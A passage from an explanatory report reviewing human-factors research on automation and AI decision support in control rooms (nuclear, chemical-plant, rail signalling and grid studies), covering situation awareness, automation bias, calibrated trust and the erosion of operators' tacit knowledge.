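| Awareness questionnaire | Higher | F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3, 63) = 14.69, p = 0.01 |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | F(3, 63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |

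F compares the differences between the four conditions with the random variation in the scores. The 63 in brackets implies that 22 operators answered the questionnaires, because in a design like this it equals (4 − 1) × (22 − 1). The results for response time and performance came from only eight crews, so a real difference was more likely to show up in the questionnaires.

The slides give effect sizes, roughly the share of the variation associated with the degree of automation, of 0.30 for awareness, 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for out-of-the-loop problems. The awareness figure isn't comparable with the other two because it comes from a separate test for a straight-line trend. Calculated in the same way as the others, it is (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11. So the effect on operators' complaints about the automation was larger than the gain in awareness.

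### The dispute over the nuclear study

Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms. The most important is that the failure was in a valve, not in the procedure system. They wanted to see what crews did when the system stopped working, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical condition. They thought it plausible that a more automated aid would help a crew deal with a fault in the plant if the aid itself kept working.

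Jamieson and Skraaning partly answer this by pointing out that the stuck valve also halted the procedure system, because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they also use three aviation incidents to argue against a narrow definition of failure. But even under a broader definition, this experiment did not test bad advice. Operators can see that something is wrong when a procedure stops, but they get no such sign when a recommended grid layout is based on yesterday's network file.

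Another criticism is that the hypothesis compares routine work with failures, but the study didn't measure routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning said so in the 2019 article, but their slides and their 2018 paper had both listed a result for this experiment under routine performance and left the column for failures empty. It seems that even the people who ran the analysis could classify a plant fault handled with a working aid as either routine work or a failure.

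The awareness questionnaire is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues object that knowing a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. The timing is also a problem, because by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what it had not understood when the valve stuck.

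Jamieson and Skraaning reply that experienced operators keep a running memory of events, and that the stuck valve came up repeatedly during the scenario. That makes the questionnaire a reasonable measure of whether crews knew what mattered, but it can't show whether they knew the state of the plant when they had to act.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to rule out an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. To address the small sample, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects of automation on response time (p = 0.78) and task performance (p = 0.70) were still far from significant. They calculated a statistical power of 0.94, which means a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed. This answers the criticism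 well for large effects, but the analysis could have missed a smaller one. When failures are expensive, handling them even slightly worse may outweigh years of routine savings.

The last criticism from Wickens and colleagues is that the 2019 article played down the operators' own ratings, which fitted the lumberjack hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning think the ratings may reflect dislike of unfamiliar software. That is possible, but these were licensed operators describing their own work, and their discomfort could be an early sign of trouble that a study of eight crews and one kind of fault was too limited to reveal.

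The study is decent evidence that more automation doesn't always make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant, but poor evidence that automation raises their awareness. It also doesn't show whether the same crews would have caught a wrong instruction from the procedure system.

### Other nuclear experiments

Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed three more nuclear simulator experiments. One, at the French power company EDF, also tested automated procedures. Routine work became more efficient with more automation, F(2, 10) = 6.80, and the researchers found no effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. The statistics imply only six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another. With so few participants, the experiment is weak evidence that automation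 does not affect failure handling.

In an experiment at Halden in 2009, automation ran the plant from a cold start up to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, videos, logs and interviews for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and process experts then examined each one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance had not occurred. But the operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, so they may have watched it more closely than they would after a few uneventful years.

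For the remaining experiment, from 1998, three specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting automatic controllers, protective functions and manual actions, and by adding up how long each was active, but they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios depending on the formula they used.

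Protective relays, dispatch programs and a new AI tool may all be running at once in a grid control room, so no single number describes how automated the room is. It is easier to identify what one tool has taken over from the operator and compare the operator's work with and without it.

### When the automation itself is at fault

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory tested the kind of failure that Wickens and colleagues had in mind, but in a much simpler setting. They built a simulated chemical plant that psychology students could run after a little training. They then compared four arrangements, in which participants did everything by hand, chose from actions the software proposed, decided which of four tasks to hand over to it, or only supervised it and took over if necessary.

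Their first experiment, with 101 students, found no difference between choosing from proposals and handing over tasks. The researchers thought the training might have been too short and the work too hectic for anyone to build much awareness. They revised the simulator for a second experiment, in which the automation sometimes failed.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the second experiment supported the lumberjack hypothesis. More automation improved results in normal operation but led to lower awareness and worse results after a fault. Manual control was less efficient but steadier. The researchers had hoped to avoid this trade-off by letting people decide what to hand over to the automation. This improved normal operation, but those people handled faults no better than people who chose from proposals.

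The arrangement in which people chose from proposals most resembles TenneT's GridOptions, where operators pick a strategy from a table. Le Blanc and colleagues found that this arrangement preserved the ability to manage faults about as well as manual control did. That is encouraging for such tools, but participants had to make frequent adjustments, which kept them busy with the process, while a grid operator may look at a day-ahead table once in an evening. Participants also had no professional knowledge to lose or to fall back on.

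The experiments conflict less than the dispute suggests. Harm was clear among novices whose automation failed, but licensed operators showed none when a valve failed and their automated aid kept working. Because these experiments differ in both the people and the type of failure, they cannot show how much professional experience would protect an operator against a faulty tool. The 2005 study tested experienced air traffic controllers with a faulty tool, and its results leaned weakly towards harm.

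### An AI recommender in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The automation in the nuclear experiments followed written procedures. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested a tool that diagnoses a fault and recommends a response, which is closer to the tools now reaching grid companies. They simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, with 80 different alarms, some of them irrelevant. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. All of them had plant diagrams, an alarm list and procedures on screen, and 25 also had a box with suggestions from the AI.

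The recommender uses a network of probabilities that links valve settings, flows, pressures and possible accidents. It covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. For each possible action a, it multiplies the value U of every outcome h by the probability of that outcome given the measurements e, then adds the results: EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e). A tank explosion, for instance, counts as a loss of about $1 million. The software recommends the action with the highest total.

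The network works with ranges, so a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, picks an exact value. In one scenario the network recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program chose 5.6. The software ignores the second program's value if it falls outside the recommended range.

Participants went through three faults. In the first, the automatic control of the nitrogen that keeps up the pressure in a tank stopped working, and they had to set the flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump power in the meantime. In the third, a cooling fault needed a repair on site, and they had to keep the reactor from overheating until it was fixed. The average times, in seconds, come from 21 people in each group:

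| Fault | First reaction without AI | First reaction with AI | Corrective response without AI | Corrective response with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Reactor cooling | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with the AI reacted much faster to both nitrogen faults. They also completed the right response sooner when the nitrogen supply failed. For the nitrogen control fault, the difference in time to complete the response was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but people with the AI did better on the overall performance rating. None of the differences was significant for the cooling fault, the hardest of the three.

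The aided group did worse, however, on the SPAM questions, which were asked during each scenario and covered monitoring, planning and intervention. Its scores were significantly lower for monitoring, intervention and the index that combines all three, and slightly but not significantly lower for planning. SART scores did not differ between the groups, so the people with the AI did not feel less aware than the others. In a real control room, this would mean that operators could not be relied on to report their own reduced awareness.

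Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied too heavily on the AI, while those who worked through the full procedures took longer but understood the situation better. Eye-tracking data from the same experiment support this. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures during critical alarms. They also opened fewer of the detailed diagrams of each part of the plant. Consulting procedures and diagrams is the kind of active checking that Endsley and Kiris thought automation would displace.

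The effect on workload was smaller than the researchers' summary suggests. The aided group reported less frustration, but overall workload scores did not differ (p = 0.59). In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) later analysed bodily measurements from 41 participants. After adjusting for differences at the start, they found that the aided group's pupils were 5 to 9% smaller during critical alarms, which they take as a sign of lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Smaller pupils could mean that the AI had removed needless effort, or that participants had stopped thinking the problem through. The lower SPAM scores make the second explanation hard to rule out.

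Without SPAM, the experiment would have looked like a success. An earlier test of a decision aid for nuclear plants, which Abbas and colleagues describe, did look successful because 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and decided in 25% less time with the aid. The experimenters did not measure awareness, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out, so they would have missed any loss of it.

### Why a companion analysis reports higher awareness

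The summary of the companion analysis says that the AI increased situational awareness, and the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025), repeats this. But in the 2024 paper's comparison of the two groups, both SART and SPAM scores were lower in the group with the AI, and Abbas and colleagues describe that group's awareness as "effectively lower". The summary also gives 47 participants, while the groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

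The paper doesn't explain the contradiction. It most likely comes from correlations across individual participants. People who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often, or found them easier to understand, had higher SPAM scores, and those who deviated more from the recommended values had lower scores. Abbas and colleagues also compared three pairs of people from the aided group. In each pair, the person who used both the AI's procedure and its exact values had higher awareness than the other.

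These results describe differences among people, most or all of whom had the AI. They can't show that having it raised anyone's awareness, because people who already understood the plant better may also have found the suggestions easier to follow. The comparison between the groups is better evidence of the AI's effect, and it suggests that the AI reduced awareness.

The two papers also differ on performance. Abbas and colleagues report a higher overall performance score without the AI, while Mietkiewicz and colleagues found better performance with it. Both define the score by how quickly people recovered from the fault, but one paper may have used a scale on which a higher score means worse performance. The times in seconds don't depend on such a scale, and they were shorter with the AI.

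The link between following the AI and being aware also depends on the AI having been right. In all three scenarios, the plant failed and the AI soon gave sound advice. Its first diagnosis of the failed nitrogen supply was wrong, but it checked again after ten seconds and corrected itself. Its first remedy for the cooling fault did not work, and its next suggestion was to call the supervisor. Participants who waited for the next suggestion lost little. If the AI had stuck to its first diagnosis of the nitrogen supply, the participants who followed it most closely would have kept adjusting a valve with no nitrogen behind it while the tank pressure fell.

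## Why operators accept or override a recommendation

The AI in the formaldehyde experiment corrected itself within seconds, but a grid tool may not, so an operator who suspects a recommendation is wrong has a hard choice. Accepting it may overload a line, checking it takes time, and rejecting it may mean losing good advice. The operator's experience with the tool's earlier recommendations affects which option seems safest.

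### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's advice, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. Following wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, an operator might split a substation because the tool recommends it, even though live measurements show that the split would overload another line. Doing nothing because the tool gave no warning is an error of omission. FirstEnergy's operators made this error in 2003 when they took a lack of alarms to mean that their grid was fine.

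An operator can catch wrong advice by checking it, but can catch a missing warning only by looking at parts of the grid that the tool has not flagged. Someone who carefully checks every recommendation could therefore still miss every error of omission.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor automation less because it has been reliable. For instance, an operator may stop opening the detailed load-flow results behind a table, and this will do no harm for months.

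In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, reviews evidence from several professions. He reports that some pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, then did so in a cockpit simulation. Control-room operators may likewise be sincere but wrong when they say in a questionnaire that they would override bad advice. In a study of US clinicians, an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

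Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In 2003, crews of the US Patriot missile system fired on two friendly aircraft that the software had classified as threats, killing three people. According to a later analysis, unwarranted trust in the classification was a primary contributing factor. The crews had different jobs from grid operators and often much less time, but they were trained professionals, so this evidence is more relevant than studies of students.

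In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. A grid company that asks a second operator to countersign each recommendation may therefore gain little if each operator assumes the other has checked it.

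### Why rare errors are hard to police

Suppose a tool makes 40 recommendations a shift, an operator works 180 shifts a year, and one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real tool. The operator receives 7,200 recommendations a year, and about seven are wrong. Suppose also that a quick check against live measurements flags 90% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones:

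| | Total a year | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 7.2 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Right recommendations | 7,192.8 | 359.6 | 6,833.2 |
| All recommendations | 7,200 | 366.1 | 6,833.9 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags (6.5 / 366.1) mark real errors. The check is fairly good, but correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1, so even a low rate of false flags produces far more false flags than true ones.

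The operator would see about two flags a shift but would find a real error only about once in 28 shifts. In nearly every investigation, the operator would find that the tool had been right. The operator could reasonably conclude that the next flag is probably false too, and an operator who dismisses flags for that reason will let the real errors through.

An operator who overrode the tool at every flag would reject about 55 good recommendations for each bad one. That makes sense only if following a bad recommendation does at least 55 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which may be true when the grid is close to its limits, but not on a quiet evening. Operators therefore usually need more evidence than the flag provides before they override a recommendation.

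A second check can give an operator much more reason to act on a flag. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about six of the 24 recommendations that both checks flagged would be real errors, or one in four.

As the tool improves, each flag is less likely to mark a real error. About 15% of flags would be real errors if one recommendation in 100 were wrong, but less than 0.2% would be if one in 10,000 were. The better tool is still preferable because it makes fewer errors, but its operators get less practice at finding them. At the original rate of one in 1,000, a new operator would have a 55% chance of seeing no wrong recommendations in the first 15 shifts (0.999⁶⁰⁰). This can lead to what Stein calls "learned carelessness", in which people learn from a reliable tool that checking is usually unnecessary.

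The calculation counts only wrong advice. Any problems the tool failed to report are in addition to the seven errors, and the check would miss them because it covers only recommendations.

### Expert signallers with three levels of automation

On British railways, signallers set the routes that trains take and decide which train goes through a junction first. Since the late 1980s, some signalling centres have had Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a program that makes these decisions in routine cases while a signaller watches. ARS sets routes from the timetable and decides which train has priority when late trains conflict, following programmed rules rather than learning from data. Unlike TenneT's GridOptions, it does not wait for approval, so a signaller who disagrees has to step in before it sets the route.

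On railways, a separate system called the interlocking blocks conflicting routes, whether a signaller or Automatic Route Setting (ARS) requests them. An ARS mistake therefore usually delays a train or sends it the wrong way rather than causing a collision. Grid operators have no equivalent protection, because relays act after a fault and do not stop anyone from choosing a layout that breaks the N-1 rule.

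*Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015) reports a simulator experiment with six rail signallers from a large London signal box. All had at least five years' experience there and knew the area and the software. Each worked through the same part of the timetable three times: once with Automatic Route Setting (ARS) setting the routes, once with the option of setting up auto-routes, and once setting every route by hand. An auto-route is a fixed path that every arriving train follows until the signaller cancels it.

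Each run lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains around it. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 9, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable:

| | ARS | Auto-routes | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload in normal running | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Workload after the platform closed | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
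| Average performance over the whole run | 84.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Spread between signallers (standard deviation) | 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Workload was lowest with ARS throughout, but it roughly doubled when the platform closed. The signallers then had to route trains around the closed platform themselves, while ARS went on running the rest of the area. ARS lowered workload by 2.6 points compared with manual work in normal running, but by only 1.8 during the disruption. Researchers call automation "clumsy" when it helps less in busy periods than in quiet ones.

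Signallers performed best and most consistently with ARS. Their performance was significantly better than with manual work, but not significantly better than with auto-routes, and two of the six scored higher with auto-routes. The simulator gave only one score per run, so the scores cannot show how much of the benefit remained after the platform closed.

The researchers also recorded how the signallers watched their screens, counting monitoring as active when a signaller sat up and passive when the signaller sat back. With ARS, passive monitoring took up about six minutes of each 15-minute half on average, compared with four minutes for auto-routes and less than half a minute for manual work. Passive monitoring with ARS fell sharply when the platform closed, and active monitoring rose to about the level of the other two conditions. However, the signallers became more attentive after a researcher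 told them about the problem, and operators get no such notice when a recommendation is wrong.

The published article does not cover situation awareness, because rail researchers had no validated way to measure it. Nora Balfe's doctoral thesis, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010), describes the experiment in more detail and includes a trial measure in which the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions. They found no differences between the levels of automation. Signallers could not recall many of the train positions and names even when they had set every route themselves, perhaps because they remembered where to look rather than what the screen showed. The trial measure therefore provides little evidence about whether ARS weakened their awareness.

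The experiment is good evidence that automation can reduce experts' workload and make their results more consistent, though the sample was small and the runs were short. It provides little evidence about catching errors, because signallers forced the routes they wanted during the disruption. Balfe and colleagues therefore could not measure how often ARS would have been wrong or how many mistakes the signallers would have missed.

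### Working with software that signallers could not predict

Interviews give a better idea of why signallers overrode ARS. Balfe interviewed eight working signallers and two former ones, and studied earlier video recordings from the control centre at Liverpool Street in London. Most of the signallers liked ARS and relied on it when trains were on time. When trains ran late, many could not tell what it would do next, even after years of use. One signaller who had used it for 17 years said it still surprised him.

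One difficulty was that the display did not show which route ARS was about to set. A signaller could query ARS about a particular train, but the program recalculated priorities every ten seconds, so its answer could be out of date before it set the route. "It won't necessarily tell you the truth," one signaller said. Most signallers also had only a vague idea of how the program weighed one late train against another. Some assumed it must be consistent because it was a computer, but they did not know which factors had changed from one day to the next.

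This made cooperation difficult. To plan around a late freight train, a signaller needs to know whether ARS will send it ahead of the passenger trains. Signallers who could not predict this had to watch the junction closely or prevent ARS from acting there. To prevent it, they often used reminders, which are electronic markers that block a route. Reminders are mainly for safety, such as keeping trains away from people working on the track. One signaller worried that colleagues who constantly placed and removed them to steer ARS might remove one that was protecting somebody. Balfe suggested a separate control for steering ARS, with a different name and appearance.

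*Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) draws design principles from interviews with ten users of ARS. These users' accounts cannot show how often ARS made poor decisions, but they do show why an operator might override a tool that is usually right. If the operator cannot tell in advance which cases the tool will get wrong, stepping in early may be the only way to prevent a mistake.

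*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a later field study, compared what signallers thought of ARS with what they did. The researchers observed 21 experienced signallers at four centres in 24 late-afternoon sessions of 90 minutes each, recording the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 27% of the time monitoring passively, 21% monitoring actively, 9% intervening and 22% in quiet time, doing something unrelated to signalling.

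Individual signallers differed widely from these averages. Interventions took up between 1% and 19% of their time, and quiet time between 4% and 66%, although signallers on the same workstation handled nearly the same trains. One signaller did not use ARS at all. But no one left the desk for as long as three minutes, which suggests that even those who trusted the software felt they needed to monitor it.

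Signallers must have been taking in some information during passive monitoring, because they often intervened after a spell of sitting back. Balfe and colleagues suggest that experts monitor passively to save effort and become more active when they expect to make a decision. However, posture is a rough guide to attention. In the pilot study, the observer sometimes could not tell whether a signaller leaning back with hands behind the head was looking at the screens.

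After the observations, the signallers answered 19 questions about ARS. The researchers compared the eight who had intervened least with the five who had intervened most, relative to others on the same workstation. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Nearly everyone agreed that it did well in normal running and badly during disruption.

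The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence for trust in real safety-critical systems. That is plausible when all the users already know that the system is reliable, but the statistical evidence is modest. The researchers compared answers to 19 questions for monitoring, intervention and quiet time, making 57 tests in total. Nine results were significant, when about three would be expected by chance alone. The study also cannot show whether understanding ARS led people to leave it alone, or whether leaving it alone gave them more opportunity to see how it worked.

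Leaving ARS alone may also indicate automation bias. Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to agree that ARS was correct when they were uncertain about a route. Such trust may be sensible when ARS has a good record, but it would also lead signallers to miss a rare error.

More recent research has tested AI in rail control far less thoroughly. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 recent studies in depth, only two of them on railways. One of the two, from 2024, combined real-time decision support with personalised explanations and feedback that let users compare themselves with colleagues. Twelve of the 25 studies discussed trust, but few measured it rigorously. *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* applies the principles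 from the ARS interviews to software that re-plans timetables, crews and trains after a disruption. This work is useful for designing tools, but it does not show how often signallers would accept a wrong AI recommendation.

### A neural network for grid contingencies

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested its AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which is much closer to a grid operator's work. ACAT recommends actions when contingency analysis shows that losing one element would break a limit. It compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out a series of actions. A neural network trained on simulated grid states then checks whether those actions would cause new problems.

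The trial had one participant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents the trial mainly as a demonstration of how to evaluate such a tool at an early stage. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account, describes the participant as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control room operation.

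He spent parts of three days in a replica of a grid control room. After training, he worked through seven scenarios on a standard test network, each with and without ACAT, and then repeated three without it. The researchers ordered the scenarios so that he would not see the same one twice in a day. One console represented the live grid, and he could test a remedy on another first. He also had a printed operations manual and was free to ignore ACAT.

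In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the manual on every aspect of trust in the questionnaire. His average ratings in those scenarios were between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the manual. He had practical reasons. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often. Operators do this only as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without disconnecting anyone.

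He rated his workload as low, with little difference between the two conditions. But heart-rate measurements suggested that he made more mental effort with ACAT in three of the six scenarios with enough data. Such effort tends to make the time between heartbeats vary less. The evidence was weaker or mixed in two other scenarios, and in the sixth he seemed to work harder without ACAT. He said that interpreting ACAT's recommendations took longer than solving the problem himself.

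His results in two scenarios suggest that the tool may have been more useful than he thought. The researchers penalized each solution for how much it changed the grid, since changing generators' output costs money and switching equipment carries risk. When a transformer failed in one scenario, his penalty on the live console was 182 with ACAT, compared with 369 and 285 in his two runs without it. But he had already solved that scenario without the tool, so he may have done better because he remembered it. In another, which began with the loss of a 345-kilovolt line, his penalty was 491 with ACAT and 568 without. He did that one with the tool first, so practice cannot explain the better result.

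Even so, his trust in ACAT stayed low in both scenarios, and he took longer to complete both with it. In four of the other five scenarios, the penalty on the live console was higher with ACAT than in his first run without it. In the fifth, the difference was negligible.

The trial had only one participant, who may not be typical, so its results cannot show how operators in general would respond. The trial also cannot separate the effect of AI advice from the effects of the number labels, the short training and this engineer's habits. It does give the developers a list of faults to correct, and the order of the runs is a reminder to check for practice effects in larger trials.

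### Overriding a good tool

Researchers call it misuse when people rely on automation they should not, and disuse when they reject automation that would have helped. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe their participant's behaviour as disuse. That seems fair for the scenario with the lost line, where he did better with the tool but still did not trust it. But overriding ACAT was the right decision where it recommended disconnecting customers unnecessarily.

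Operators' confidence is a poor guide to whether their decisions are right. In laboratory studies with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which Balfe and colleagues summarise, people tended to work by hand when they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. ACAT's participant gave his own performance the highest possible rating in every scenario, although in three of them at least one of his solutions left the grid outside its limits. In one run he found a remedy on the test console that removed every violation, but the violations returned when he left out a step on the live console because he was sure he did not need it.

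Even experienced operators can mistake good advice for bad. Balfe interviewed a signaller who worked with a simpler version of ARS and found it very predictable. One day it sent a train in a direction he did not expect, and he thought it was an error. He checked the timetable before stepping in and found that the train's route had changed and ARS was right, so he avoided a wrong override. He had been relying on an old plan, much as MISO's monitoring program used outdated information in 2003.

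An operator who rejects a tool after its first mistake may make more errors without it. If the gains and losses in the clinicians' study simply added up across cases, a tool would help overall as long as it misled people in fewer than about 20% of cases (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). In a 2007 meta-analysis, Wickens and Dixon estimated that automation is worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. Neither figure is a safe target for a power grid, where one bad switching decision can do far more harm than many good ones prevent.

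The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool only as far as its performance in the situation justifies. Rail signallers did this roughly, paying little attention to automatic route setting (ARS) on plain stretches of track and watching it closely at junctions. A grid operator could similarly accept a familiar layout on an ordinary evening but check the recommendation thoroughly when several lines are out of service.

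A grid company cannot use the number of overrides to tell whether its operators have reached this point. In the field study, a signaller who intervened often may have been correcting mistakes by ARS, preventing delays or undoing good routes. The observers recorded every use of the controls, but not whether the trains ran better afterwards.

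## Operators' unwritten knowledge and how automation may erode it

Operators need to know their particular grid to decide which recommendations to check thoroughly, and no manual contains all of that knowledge. They learn which alarm goes off every time it rains, which line sags most in hot weather and which power station responds more slowly than expected from its registered figures. Such know-how, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words, is called tacit knowledge.

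Operators' unwritten knowledge matters most when a recommendation looks reasonable. Suppose that losing line B would overload line A, and a tool recommends that one plant cut its output by 25 megawatts while another raises its output by 25. The second plant has a registered rate of 1 megawatt a minute, so the change should take 25 minutes, and the operator has 30 minutes to correct the problem. But an operator who has called that plant on many cold mornings expects the change to take 40 minutes. The tool's remedy would then come too late, even though the software calculated correctly from the registered figures.

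### What experienced operators know

Von Meier's *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation* (2002) describes this knowledge in detail, drawing on interviews with 71 people at five American electricity companies and one German one. Most were operators and engineers of local distribution networks. The operators knew of differences that an engineer's diagram doesn't show, such as that one transformer might overheat more than another with the same rating, or that one relay tripped slightly faster than another at the same setting. They expected equipment to behave as it had in the past, even when analysis suggested otherwise.

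When data ran short, operators recalled similar situations and judged by feel whether a step would work. They used facts and knowledge of causes, but might not have been able to list everything they had weighed. They also enjoyed telling stories in which their intuition had beaten an engineer's prediction. Such stories are a poor measure of the intuition's accuracy, since people have less reason to retell the failures. Von Meier accepts that both operators' intuition and engineers' analysis can be wrong.

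*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how operators use this experience. It builds on a model that the psychologist Gary Klein developed from studies of firefighters. Cues such as alarms and flows remind the operator of earlier events. The operator forms an explanation, checks it against the displays, imagines what a remedy would do and, if there is time, tests it with the grid software. The operator considers one option at a time until one looks good enough, rather than comparing a long list.

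In their example, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two each carry 70% of their limit. The operator imagines losing one of these and adds its load to the other, which gives 140%. The contingency analysis gives 134.8%. If an AI summary misplaced the decimal point and reported an overload of 3.48% instead of 34.8%, an operator expecting about 40% would notice, but would probably miss an error that changed the figure to 30%. Anderson and colleagues also warn that experienced operators usually know the direction of an effect but find it very hard to estimate its size when the grid is in an unusual state. Experience therefore helps operators most with catching large errors in familiar conditions.

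### How they learn it

Operators learn much of what they know by acting and seeing the result. An operator who switches in a capacitor, a device that supports voltage, sees how far the voltage rises and can compare that with what happened last time. Many operators in the United States also bring knowledge from earlier jobs on line or substation crews, or from running reactors and power systems on naval vessels.

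For *Defining Expertise in the Electric Grid Control Room*, Adams and Hannigan (2016) interviewed 13 operators, along with managers, at a distribution company in Vermont. Interviewees said people counted as experts after about seven to nine years in the control room. Operators in the top grade could comfortably sketch an area of the network from memory, while those two grades below could not. Interviewees thought that safety knowledge and electrical principles would transfer to another company's control room but details of the local system would not. The researchers collected opinions about expertise and did not test whether the people named as experts made better decisions.

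Operators also learn some of this unwritten knowledge from colleagues. At shift handover, an operator can explain that a relay malfunctioned overnight and what fixed it, so the next shift learns from an event it did not see. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* (2017) describes skilled operators as people who recognise patterns and keep a stock of scenarios to guide action. Operators add new scenarios to that stock when they experience a crisis.

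Operators can also learn from disagreement. In interviews for *Navigating the Future Control Room* (Svensson, Osvalder and Borell, 2024), grid staff said that operators who read the data differently hold short meetings to find the best decision. The interviewees hoped that future tools would remove this uncertainty. If the tools did, junior operators would have fewer chances to hear why senior colleagues disagreed.

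### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation could weaken the human abilities it still depends on. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft. In her account, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a plant fault or a misjudged action.

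It also requires knowledge of the process. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that process knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators who learn it in a classroom without suitable exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than on an average day. The first people to monitor an automated plant may manage because they used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may require the greatest investment in training.

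She also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. The operator does not have time to repeat every calculation and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Grid operators make that judgement largely from the knowledge that automation may erode.

### Does the argument hold for grids?

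Operators can lose practice in some skills even when their work gets busier. Grid work has become busier in recent years because wind and solar output is hard to predict, which raises doubt about whether automation reduces practice at all. In *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a hydropower specialist says the work has moved from monitoring towards action. But operators who choose from a table of recommended layouts can make decisions all evening while the software does the searching. Bainbridge similarly thought that computer advice gave people no practice in working out a solution.

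There is strong evidence that unused skills decay, although the rate varies widely. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined results from 53 articles and found that after more than a year without practice, average performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower than before the break. On a test where trained people average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, the average would fall to 66, lower than about 92% of the original scores. The studies covered many kinds of tasks, so grid operators' skills may decay by a different amount.

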